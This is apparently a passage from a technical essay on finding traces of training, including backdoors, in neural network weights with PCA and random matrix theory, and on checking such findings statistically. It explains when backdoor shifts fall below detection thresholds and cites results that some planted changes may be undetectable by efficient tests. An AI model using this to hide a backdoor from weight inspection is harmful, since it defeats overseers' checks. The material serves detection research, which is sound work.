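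Take a layer of $n$ neurons with $d$ weights each, and draw every weight independently from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. The true variance is then one in every direction. PCA still reports unequal variances, because it picks out the directions along which this particular draw happens to vary most. The differences are largest when there are few neurons and many weights per neuron, so the theory works with the ratio $\gamma=d/n$. In a large layer, according to the Marchenko-Pastur law, the reported variances range up to

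$$(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2.$$

For 512 neurons with 2,048 weights each, $\gamma$ is 4 and the noise edge is 9, so the first component seems to have nine times its true variance. This is partly because the total variance is about 2,048, but 512 centred points span at most 511 dimensions, so the components must have an average variance of about 4.

Now add a trace. Give the weights extra variance $\theta$ along one hidden direction, as if training had added a random multiple of one fixed pattern to each neuron. Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, set out what PCA does with such data as $n$ and $d$ grow. If $\theta$ is at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$, the largest variance stays at the noise edge and the first component is practically perpendicular to the hidden direction. Above $\sqrt{\gamma}$, the largest variance rises to $(1+\theta)(1+\gamma/\theta)$, and the first component begins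 to line up with the hidden direction:

$$\cos^2=\frac{1-\gamma/\theta^2}{1+\gamma/\theta}.$$

A squared cosine of 1 means that PCA has found the direction exactly. The value $\theta=\sqrt{\gamma}$ is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché threshold, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who studied the closely related case of complex numbers in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*.

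The formulas describe very large matrices, but similar ones work well for smaller matrices. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, added two patterns to random 100×200 matrices and compared the directions from the SVD with the true ones. The squared cosines averaged 0.940 and 0.859, close to the predicted 0.939 and 0.860.

### Filters and fully connected neurons

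The threshold depends heavily on the layer's shape. A convolution layer with 256 input and 256 output channels has 65,536 filters of nine weights, which makes $\gamma$ tiny.

| Layer | $\gamma$ | Noise edge | Threshold for $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 filters of 9 weights | 0.00014 | 1.02 | 0.012 |
| 512 neurons of 2,048 weights | 4 | 9 | 2 |

In the convolution layer, PCA can detect a direction with little more than 1% extra variance. At 5% extra variance the squared cosine is already 0.94. (These figures are rough, since nine is a small number for a theory about large $d$.)

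In the fully connected layer, the true variance along the hidden direction must be more than three times the ordinary variance before PCA shows anything. Even at $\theta=3$ the squared cosine is

$$\frac{1-4/9}{1+4/3}\approx 0.24,$$

which puts the first component about 61 degrees away from the true direction. Its reported variance is 9.3, barely above the noise edge of 9, although the true variance is 4. As a share of the total, this component explains about 0.46% of the variance, and pure noise would give 0.44%. A squared cosine of 0.9 would take a $\theta$ of about 37.

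The direction is easier to find when a layer has more neurons and fewer weights per neuron. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* cites a result by Johnstone and Lu that the first component converges to the true direction only if $\gamma$, the number of weights per neuron divided by the number of neurons, shrinks to zero.

Random noise was not the main obstacle in the filter studies. Purely random filters would have about 11% of their variance on each of the nine components, whereas Gavrikov and Keuper found 67% on the first component of ordinarily trained networks. A low-ranked trace in such filters can still show up in the later components, but examining those components won't reveal a trace below the threshold, because it is spread thinly over all nine.

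The same arithmetic applies when each point is a whole network. In the earlier example of small recurrent networks, a backdoor shifted each of 4,364 weights by 0.06 standard deviations, which added a relative variance of about 3.9 along one direction. PCA would need more than about 280 networks to detect this shift. With 100 networks the threshold is 6.6, so the plot would show no separation even if no other direction varied more.

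### One shifted row among ten

Fields and colleagues tested the last layer's row sums because a backdoor can increase the weights in the row for its target class. Suppose a last layer has ten rows of 512 weights with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a backdoor has raised every weight in one row by 0.01.

The shift adds 5.12 to the row's sum. Random row sums have a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{512}\approx 1.13$, so the shift moves the sum by about 4.5 standard deviations. Dixon's $Q$ would typically be about 0.5, which exceeds the published threshold of 0.468 for eight rows. The threshold for ten rows is lower.

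PCA would probably miss the same shift. The row has moved a distance of $0.01\sqrt{512}\approx 0.226$ along the direction that weights all features equally. Since one row in ten has moved, the added variance is

$$0.1\times 0.9\times 0.226^2\approx 0.0046.$$

This is about 1.8 times the ordinary variance of 0.0025, well below the threshold of $\sqrt{512/10}\approx 7.2$ times. The shift would have to be about twice as large, 0.02 per weight, to begin to show in the first component.

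The distances between rows also show why a plot would fail to reveal the shifted row. Two ordinary rows lie about 1.60 apart, and the shifted row lies about 1.62 from each of the others. That difference is smaller than the random variation in these distances, which is around 0.05.

Ten rows are too few for the threshold to be exact. *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2013) shows that, for small samples with many variables, whether PCA finds the hidden direction depends on $d$ divided by the product of $n$ and the variance along that direction. PCA finds the direction when this ratio is close to zero and fails when it is large. Here the ratio is $512/(10\times 2.8)$, or about 18, which also suggests that PCA will fail.

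The row sum does better because Fields and colleagues fixed its direction in advance. The shift has to exceed the noise along only that direction, whereas to show up in PCA it has to stand out against the directions with the most chance variation. But fixing a direction helps only if the shift lies at least partly along it. If the backdoor had raised half of the row's weights by 0.01 and lowered the other half by the same amount, the row sum would not have changed.

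### Traces that use only a few weights

Another method may succeed where PCA fails, depending on the hidden direction. Feldman and colleagues note that if every direction is equally likely, no method can reliably detect the extra variance below the threshold, however long it runs. There is a better chance of detecting it if the direction involves only a few of the $d$ weights, and methods that look for such directions are called sparse PCA. A small trigger in the corner of an image might leave this kind of trace in a fully connected first layer, where each column belongs to one pixel.

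In the earlier example of a layer of 512 neurons with 2,048 weights each, a trace with $\theta=1.5$ is below the PCA threshold of 2. If all the extra variance falls on a single weight, that column has a variance of 2.5 while the others have variances of about 1, give or take 0.06, so it stands out immediately in a list of column variances. If 20 weights share the extra variance equally, each of their columns has a variance of 1.075, which is well within the range expected by chance.

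An analyst who knew which 20 weights to examine could run PCA on those columns alone. The threshold would drop to $\sqrt{20/512}\approx 0.2$, and the trace would be obvious. Without that knowledge, the analyst would face about $10^{48}$ possible sets of 20 weights out of 2,048.

Faster methods avoid exhaustive search. Diagonal thresholding, which Johnstone and Lu proposed, keeps only the columns with the largest variances. Covariance thresholding measures how much each pair of columns varies together, sets the small values to zero and finds the leading direction of what remains. It can recover a direction that uses up to about $\sqrt{n}$ weights, while Feldman and colleagues describe the limit for exhaustive search as roughly $n/\log d$.

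For a layer of 512 neurons with 2,048 weights each, these limits are about 23 and 67. For 16,384 neurons with 4,096 weights each, they are 128 and nearly 2,000. These figures ignore constant factors that depend on $\theta$, so they show how the gap grows with layer size but not exactly where it lies.

A trace within this gap may be detectable in principle but not by any known efficient method. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension*, gave a reason to think that no such method exists. They linked the task to the planted clique problem, which involves detecting a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network. If the group is large enough, it is almost certainly the only one of its size, so a search through every possible group would find it. They showed that an efficient method with the best possible detection rate for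 sparse components would also detect small planted cliques efficiently, which researchers believe to be impossible.

*Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (2014) extends the argument from detecting a sparse direction to estimating it, and assumes only that finding the whole clique is hard. Both results depend on an unproven assumption about planted cliques. Cryptographic work has also proved, under hardness assumptions, that some hidden changes to simple networks cannot be detected by any efficient test.

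### Networks whose weights still look mostly random

The formulas assume that everything apart from the trace is independent random noise. The weights are random in this way before training, but a trained layer also contains whatever else the network has learned.

In some image classifiers, the assumption holds well. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10. Before training, the singular values of its weights followed the Marchenko-Pastur law. After training, most followed a slightly modified version of the law, and a few had become larger than random weights would produce.

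They also examined AlexNet and VGG, two larger image classifiers. The spacing between neighbouring singular values matched that of random matrices, and mainly the directions with the largest singular values looked non-random in the large networks. For networks like these, the noise edge is a reasonable guide to which directions are worth examining.

Nishikawa and colleagues counted the singular values above a cutoff set slightly higher than the edge, because in a finite matrix chance can push a value just past the edge.

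| Layer | Singular values | Above the edge, MNIST | Above the edge, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, second layer | 512 | 20 | 95 |
| AlexNet, third convolution layer | 576 | 42 | 85 |
| AlexNet, second fully connected layer | 4,096 | 11 | 10 |

Training on the harder dataset produced more strong directions in the first two of these layers, but not in the third. As with the image filters, a difference between two spectra (each the full set of a layer's singular values) may reflect how hard the task was rather than its content.

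A layer can also learn something while its spectrum still looks random. Thamm and colleagues trained one network in a way that barely changed its weights. The spectrum of its second hidden layer remained almost exactly as random as at the start, yet the network reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 55.2% after ordinary training. Resetting that layer to its starting weights reduced accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something.

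Subtracting the starting weights from the trained weights revealed non-random directions at the top of the spectrum of the difference. This helps because the random starting weights can hide a weak change. In a 512×512 layer with starting weights of this kind, random singular values reach about 2, and a change with a single direction needs a strength above 1 to stand out. A change of strength 0.9 would not stand out in the SVD of the trained weights, but the SVD of the difference would recover it exactly if nothing else had changed.

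Developers rarely publish a network's random starting weights, so this option is mostly available for fine-tuned models, where the base model is the starting point.

### Larger networks and language models

Signal and noise are less clearly separated in modern networks. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) found that smaller and older networks have a scale that separates the two. In state-of-the-art networks they found heavy tails, meaning that the singular values continue from the bulk up to the largest with no clear break.

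Martin and Mahoney's wider work describes these tails with a power law, a curve on which large values become rarer at a fixed rate. Thamm and colleagues tested the power law on eight layers and rejected it in six. They agree that the tails are heavy but dispute their exact shape. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026), Wilson, Hodgkinson, Mahoney and colleagues fit a different heavy-tailed law to the last layers of a ResNet-50 and of Pythia-12B, a language model. Under this law, a spectrum can have a heavy tail even if no individual weight is unusually large.

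A heavy tail makes a trace of any shape harder to find. A direction can be well above the noise edge and still rank below dozens of ordinary learned patterns. The cosine formula also no longer applies directly, because those patterns are not independent noise. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental limits in structured principal component analysis and how to reach them*, show that correlations in the noise affect what can be detected, and that a method that accounts for them can recover more of the signal from the same data.

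A singular value can exceed the edge without a learned pattern across many weights, because several large weights can be enough to push it there. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) finds this by shuffling a layer's weights, which destroys any arrangement among them.

*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that trained transformers violate the assumptions of the random model, but still finds it useful to distinguish the bulk from a few strong directions. How well the random model fits depends on the matrix. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) studied the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. Their Query matrices, which help determine which other tokens a token draws on, were far from the Marchenko-Pastur law, while the matrices at the end of the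 attention blocks were close to it.

Removing singular values shows whether those below the edge matter. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) set groups of singular values to zero in the attention blocks of several language models and tested the models. Removing every value above their estimated edge from Mistral-7B lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, from 81.4% to 25.6%, which is close to guessing. In LLaMA-2-7B they instead removed an equal number of values from below the edge, about 36% of all the singular values in those blocks. The HellaSwag score fell only from 76.0% to 71.0%, but the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge where guessing scores 25%, fell from 45.8% to 32.9%.

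Their estimate of the noise seems too low. For a purely random square matrix, the formula would give about a third of the true variance, so they probably counted too many values as signal. The same error strengthens their other result, because the values they removed as noise must lie even further below the true edge. Some of what these models learned is evidently in the range where the random model predicts only noise.

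Staats and colleagues found signs of learning at the bottom of the spectrum. The singular values of a random matrix that is not square also have a lower edge, and some matrices in the MLP blocks had singular values below it. They also fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values before fine-tuning made little difference to its final accuracy, but removing the smallest tenth afterwards reduced it sharply.

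Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works largely through these weak directions. The order of the steps could also explain the result, because only the model that lost its small singular values before fine-tuning could repair the damage during it. If their conclusion is right, the traces of fine-tuning lie among the directions that an SVD of the fine-tuned weights ranks last. An SVD of the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights would instead rank the changes by their own size.

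## Separations and curves that mislead, and how to check them

PCA can miss a real trace of training, but it can also show a clear pattern unrelated to the training difference an analyst is studying. Two groups of networks may separate by chance, or because their trainers also used different settings. A series of checkpoints can form a smooth curve that random steps would produce too. Most of these errors are fairly simple to check for, although several checks require more trained networks than analysts usually have.

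### Counting networks instead of filters

Two networks can contain a million filters between them, but those filters are not a million independent pieces of evidence about the training method. All the filters in one network come from the same training run, with the same starting weights and the same order of images.

Suppose two networks each have 500,000 filters, and the filters' scores on some component have a standard deviation of 1. If the filters were independent, the two networks' average scores would typically differ by about 0.002. Now suppose changing the random seed shifts a network's average score by about 0.02. Two networks trained in exactly the same way would then differ by about 0.028, which is 14 times as much. A standard statistical test on the filters would show a highly significant difference, which would be real but caused by the random seeds rather than the training method.

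A label-shuffling test avoids this error by treating each network as one case:

1. Measure the difference between the two groups, for example with the divergence that Gavrikov and Keuper used.
2. Reassign the group labels at random, keeping all the filters of a network together, and measure the difference again.
3. Do this for every possible split. The p-value is the share of splits, including the real one, that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

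With five networks in each group, there are 252 ways to assign the group labels. Swapping the two labels does not change a two-way divergence, so only 126 of these splits are distinct. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008, which occurs when the real split gives the largest difference.

| Networks per group | Distinct splits | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
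| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 0.00001 |

With three networks per group, no difference can reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large it is.

The shuffling also has to preserve other links between networks. If one research team trained four of the networks with the same code, those four should change labels together. If each network in one group has a counterpart with the same architecture in the other, the shuffling should swap labels only within pairs. The study of adversarial training covers 13 architectures, so one robust and one ordinary network for each would give 4,096 distinct splits, which is more than enough for the test.

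Snapshots saved during one training run are not independent. In the supplement to *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen and colleagues show a UMAP plot of 60,000 points, made from 20 snapshots of each of 3,000 networks. A tight group of 20 points in such a plot may come from a single network.

### Rules that fit any labels

Perfect accuracy on the networks used to fit a linear rule is no evidence of a signature. A straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, unless all three points lie on one line. The same is true of ten points in nine or more dimensions, with a flat boundary instead of a line. A linear rule can therefore almost always separate five clean networks from five backdoored ones perfectly when each has thousands of weights, and it could do the same if the labels were assigned at random.

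Looking through many plots creates a similar problem. Ten networks, five in each group, give nine principal components. If the labels mean nothing, a given component has a 1/126 chance of separating the groups perfectly, and the chance that at least one of the nine does so is about 7%. An analyst who repeats the PCA for 20 layers has 180 components and should expect between one and two perfect separations by chance. The label-shuffling test can allow for this if the analyst repeats the whole search for every shuffle and records the best separation each time.

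The other safeguard is to test the rule on networks left out of the fit. The analyst must also leave these networks out when choosing layers or components, as with the weights selected in the TrojAI competition. Eilertsen and colleagues split their collection by network, with 10,000 networks of varied architecture for training and 3,000 for testing.

Dividing the snapshots at random would have been a serious mistake, because most snapshots in the test set would have had close neighbours from the same run in the training set. A rule that copied the label of the nearest training snapshot could then score close to 100%, even if each network's label were random.

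A rule can also score well on a small test set by chance. Guessing would label at least eight out of ten new networks correctly about 5.5% of the time.

### Other settings that leave traces

Testing on new networks doesn't help if every network in one group also shares some other setting. For example, if all the backdoored networks, including the new ones, were trained with the same optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), a classifier that detects the optimiser will still label the new ones correctly.

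*Classifying the classifier* shows that many settings can cause this problem. Eilertsen and colleagues chose each network's settings at random, then tested whether classifiers could identify each setting from 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of an average network. The classifiers were not given the architecture or the weights' location in the network.

The method of setting the starting weights was the easiest to identify, followed by the activation function (such as ReLU) and the optimiser. The dataset left a significant trace but was generally harder to identify than those three. Batch size, the number of images per training step, was the hardest. Training data may therefore leave a weaker trace than routine technical choices do.

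For networks with one fixed architecture, linear classifiers fitted to summary statistics of each layer did almost as well as the larger classifiers for several settings, and it was possible to see which statistics the linear classifiers relied on.

| Setting | Options | Most useful statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 4 | Spread over the whole network |
| Activation function | 4 | Running averages stored by the fully connected layers |
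| Optimiser | 3 | Biases of the convolution layers |
| Dataset | 5 | Largest differences between neighbouring weights in the first convolution layer |

The result for starting weights concerns the method used to set them, such as the scale of the random numbers, and not the random seed. It may exaggerate how much this method matters in practice, because networks that people download are more likely to have started in similar ways. One of the options tested set every starting weight to 0.1, and another drew the weights with a standard deviation of 1. The other two used Glorot initialisation, a standard method that adjusts the spread to the size of the layer. For a layer with 128 inputs and 64 outputs, the Glorot standard deviation is about 0.1, so the spread of the random options could differ by a factor of ten.

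Analysts should match these settings between the groups they compare, or choose them at random, as Eilertsen and colleagues did. Random choice prevents one setting from regularly occurring with another, but discarding failed networks can bring back some of these pairings. Eilertsen and colleagues removed about 2,500 of the 13,000 networks with varied architectures because they had learned too little. Networks that combined constant starting weights with a sigmoid activation function failed most often, so that combination must be rarer among the remaining networks than in the original random sample.

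Removing the most revealing weights is a poor substitute for matching. In a preliminary experiment, Eilertsen and colleagues removed the biases and normalisation weights before testing their classifiers on short stretches of weights. Performance did not change significantly, although those weights had been the most useful for identifying the optimiser and activation function with linear classifiers. Limiting the analysis to one layer may not help either, because the fully connected layers alone gave some indication of the filter size in the convolution layers.

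A difference in accuracy is another possible cause of a separation. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) found that the accuracy of 120,000 convolutional networks, trained on four datasets, could be predicted well from their weights alone. The predictors could also rank networks by accuracy when those networks were trained on a dataset not used to train the predictors. If backdoored networks are slightly less accurate than clean ones, a classifier may be detecting the lower accuracy rather than the backdoor.

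Matching networks on accuracy needs care because the training method may itself affect accuracy. Adversarial training, for example, usually lowers accuracy on clean images, so matching robust networks with ordinary ones would require choosing unusually accurate robust networks or unusually inaccurate ordinary ones. Either choice could introduce a new difference. Reporting the comparison both with and without matching is safer.

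When retraining is too expensive, an analyst can relabel the existing networks by optimiser, or by another suspected setting, and repeat the analysis. If the two sets of labels largely agree and the optimiser separates the networks as clearly as the supposed signature does, the plot cannot show which of the two caused the separation.

### Comparing networks with reordered neurons

Permutation symmetry makes distances between separately trained networks unreliable. As Eilertsen and colleagues point out, two networks trained with the same settings may be farther apart than two trained with different settings. An analyst can reorder each network's neurons to match a reference, as Git Re-Basin does, or describe the weights in a way that does not depend on neuron order.

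Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse*, take the second approach. They join all of a network's weights into one list, from the first layer to the last, and divide the list into 32 equal stretches. They then make a histogram of each stretch, with 32 bins between −5 and 5. This gives a descriptor of 1,024 numbers for a network of any size.

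In the earlier example, a layer with neurons (3, 1) and (−1, 2) was 5.8 away from the same layer with its neurons swapped. If the whole layer falls within one stretch, the two versions have identical histograms, so the distance between them is zero. The descriptor still records how the weights change with depth, because each stretch has its own histogram.

Eilertsen and colleagues compared the descriptor with PCA scores and several other representations of 2,448 networks from their earlier collection, using linear classifiers and five-fold cross-validation. The descriptor was clearly better overall at revealing settings such as the optimiser and starting weights. Most of the other representations could not distinguish these settings.

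This comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from ignoring neuron order. The networks also had different architectures, so the same position in two lists could belong to different layers. PCA would have worked poorly on these networks even if their neurons had been in a consistent order.

The descriptor has limits of its own:

- **Reordering can still change it.** If a boundary between two stretches falls inside a layer, swapping neurons can move weights from one histogram to the other.
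- **So can rescaling.** In a ReLU network, it alters the histograms but not the outputs.
- **It misses small changes.** Each bin is about 0.31 wide. In a layer whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, nearly all the weights fall into the two bins beside zero, so the histogram records little more than how many are positive.

The descriptor also doesn't capture how the weights are arranged. Shuffling all the weights within each stretch would leave it unchanged but would almost certainly ruin the network. So although the descriptor can help to identify how a network was trained, networks with similar descriptors may behave very differently. In one cluster of such networks, Eilertsen and colleagues found two trained on MNIST digits, one with an accuracy of 99.0% and the other with 19.6%.

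Matching neurons to a reference keeps more information, but it can create resemblance. The matching algorithm searches for the order that makes two networks most alike, so even two random networks look more alike after matching. If the reference belongs to one of the groups being compared, matching may increase resemblance more in that group than in the other. Using a reference from outside both groups, or repeating the comparison with several references, reduces this risk.

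*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* describes two ways that classifiers for weights can also account for reordering. One builds the symmetry into the classifier's architecture, and the other trains the classifier on reordered copies of each network so that it learns to ignore the order. Neither method makes a PCA plot of the raw weights more reliable.

### Smooth curves from random steps

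PCA can also show how one network changes during training. The analyst saves the weights at regular intervals, treats each checkpoint as a point, and plots the first two components. The result is often a smooth curve, with most of the variance in those two components, which suggests that training followed a simple path.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that a completely random path looks much the same. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step:

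$$\mathbf{x}_t=\mathbf{x}_{t-1}+\boldsymbol{\xi}_t.$$

When there are many more dimensions than steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. Two positions then resemble each other only through the steps they share, which are all the steps up to the earlier of the two. PCA depends only on these resemblances, so nearly every such walk gives the same picture. Over a long walk of $n$ steps, the explained variance of component $k$ and the score at step $t$ are

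$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},\qquad s_k(t)\propto\frac1k\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right).$$

The first component holds about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%, even though the steps were drawn with no preferred direction. In a test with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves and variance shares closely matched these formulas.

The curves are Lissajous curves, which arise when a point's two coordinates follow waves of different frequencies. The first two components trace a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, and its turning point is exactly halfway through the walk. An analyst could easily mistake this turn for a change in what the network was learning.

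One way to check a curve is to repeat the PCA using only the first half of the checkpoints. A random walk gives a new parabola that turns halfway through the shorter run. If training changed direction at a particular checkpoint, the turn should stay there, as long as that checkpoint is well inside the first half.

### Comparing a training run with a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these predictions with the training of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, on ImageNet. They recorded the weights every 100 steps throughout training, and after every step during three 1,500-step periods at the start, middle and end. To make PCA feasible, they first projected the weights onto 30,000 random directions.

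The paths from the middle of training looked very much like random walks, and most components had about the variance a random walk would give them. The first component had more, particularly at the end of training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein interpret this as drift, meaning that the weights kept moving in a consistent direction.

Even slight drift has a large effect on PCA, because random steps partly cancel out while drift accumulates. Suppose a random walk has 1,000 steps of about equal length, and each step also includes a constant drift of 4.5% of that length. The drift then contributes as much variance as the random movement, and the first component's share of the variance rises from 61% to about 80%. A share well above 61% is therefore some evidence of consistent movement, but it does not mean that the individual steps were mostly in one direction.

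A network can learn even when its path looks random. The ResNet reached 71.5% accuracy on images outside its training set. The plot can't distinguish useful changes from random ones when both produce the same curve.

The best comparison is a simulated random walk with the same number of checkpoints and the same step lengths as the real run. Step lengths matter because they often shrink during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear model on artificial data and measured how its steps shrank. A random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate gave a plot very similar to the model's.

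An analyst can also test for consistent movement without PCA, by measuring the cosine similarity between successive changes in the weights. For a random walk in many dimensions, the similarity should be close to zero. The checkpoints need to be far enough apart, because many optimisers use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. With the ResNet's momentum of 0.984, the effect of one step lasts for roughly 60 more, so checkpoints several hundred steps apart would be reasonable.

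Random walks can also produce a convincing separation between two models. Suppose an analyst fine-tunes two copies of a base model on the same data with different seeds and saves 20 checkpoints of each. If both copies move at random, their paths, joined at the base model, form one long random walk. PCA of all the checkpoints then gives the usual parabola, with the base model at its turning point. One copy's checkpoints all lie on the left and the other's all lie on the right.

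The first component would separate the two copies perfectly even though their training differed only in the seed. If the copies had been trained on different data, the plot could look the same. Saving more checkpoints would make the plot look more convincing without adding any evidence about the effect of the data. Getting that evidence requires several separate runs on each dataset.

### How drawing choices change a plot

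The same weights can produce very different plots, depending on which ones the analyst includes and how the analyst prepares them. In 2020, Eilertsen and colleagues reduced the convolution weights to ten principal components, plotted them with UMAP, and saw clear patterns for the optimiser, activation function and starting weights. In 2024, they applied UMAP to PCA scores of whole networks from the same collection and found little structure.

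The 2024 plot mixed many architectures, whereas the 2020 plot covered only one and included snapshots from throughout training. Most of the untrained snapshots formed their own cluster, and some of the small outlying clusters consisted of runs that had become stuck. Part of the structure in the 2020 plot therefore came from networks that had learned little or nothing.

The 2024 paper also includes UMAP plots of the same networks made from five representations. Plots of raw weights, PCA scores and random projections showed little structure, simple statistics of the whole network gave poorly formed clusters, and the new descriptor gave distinct ones. Here the clusters agreed with the results of classifiers tested on held-out networks, which is much better support than how the plot looks.

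UMAP's number-of-neighbours setting determines how many nearby points it links to each point. A common default is 15. In a collection like that of Eilertsen and colleagues, with 20 snapshots of each network, every snapshot has 19 others from the same run. If those are its closest points, most of the links at the default setting will stay within one run, and the plot may break up into an island for each network. With 50 neighbours, many links must go to other networks, and the islands may merge. The minimum distance setting controls how tightly points can be packed, so it can make the same groups look compact or diffuse.

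A UMAP cluster is poor evidence if it disappears when the number of neighbours or the random seed changes, and even a cluster that persists may reflect dependent samples or unmatched settings. Running UMAP on random weights with the same number of points and dimensions also shows how much apparent structure it produces from noise.

Scaling can matter even more. Suppose each network's list contains 1,000 ordinary weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.02 across networks, and ten stored averages from normalisation layers, each with a standard deviation of 5. The averages contribute $10\times5^2=250$ to the total variance and the weights only $1{,}000\times0.02^2=0.4$, so a PCA plot would show almost only the averages. If the analyst divides every column by its standard deviation, the ordinary weights supply 99% of the variance.

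Both versions are valid, but a signature in the ordinary weights would be practically invisible in the first plot, and the second could hide a signature in the averages. Analysing each layer and type of weight separately avoids choosing one scale for all of them.

The choice of axes can also mislead. Plotting software often stretches each axis to fill the space, so a component with 1% of the variance can look as wide as one with 60%. A gap along the minor component may still be a real signature of training, but readers need the explained variance to see how small the gap is. They also need to know how many other components the analyst looked at before choosing that one.

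### Changing the weights that carry the signature

A signature that passes all these checks may still be a by-product of the training method, with no effect on the behaviour of interest. An analyst can test this by altering the weights that carry the signature and checking whether the behaviour changes.

If the signature is one direction in a weight difference, the analyst can subtract that direction and leave the rest of the layer alone:

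$$W'=W-\sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}.$$

For filters, the equivalent is to set every filter's score on one component to the average score. Neither change requires further training, which is better avoided before the test because the network could relearn the behaviour in other weights.

The result means little without a control. Removing an important direction can damage a network so badly that a backdoor stops working along with everything else. The invented figures below show what convincing evidence would look like:

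| Version of the network | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Backdoor works |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 95% |
| Suspected direction removed | 91% | 10% |
| Another direction of similar strength removed | 90% | 93% |

A learned direction with a similar singular value is a fairer control than a random direction. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a random direction typically captures only about 1/4,096 of an input's squared length, so removing it would hardly affect the outputs.

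The reverse experiment adds the signature to a network that lacks it. This is straightforward for copies of one base model. For separately trained networks, the analyst would first have to match the neurons, and the experiment could fail just because the matching was poor. The two experiments can have different results. For example, if a backdoor also depends on changes in other layers, removing a direction may stop it, while adding that direction to a clean copy does nothing.

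If the behaviour survives when the signature is removed, the network may have a second mechanism for that behaviour, or the signature may never have contributed to it. The signature can still help identify how the network was trained. For example, a trace of the optimiser in the biases would identify the optimiser even if the network worked equally well without that trace.

Symmetry can sometimes show, without an experiment, that a difference in weights doesn't cause a behavior. Suppose backdoored ReLU networks have larger first-layer weights than clean ones. An analyst can shrink each neuron's incoming weights and bias to the size found in clean networks and enlarge its outgoing weights by the same factor. This removes the difference in first-layer size but doesn't change the network's output for any input, including those that contain the trigger. The size of the first-layer weights alone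 therefore cannot be what makes the backdoor work.
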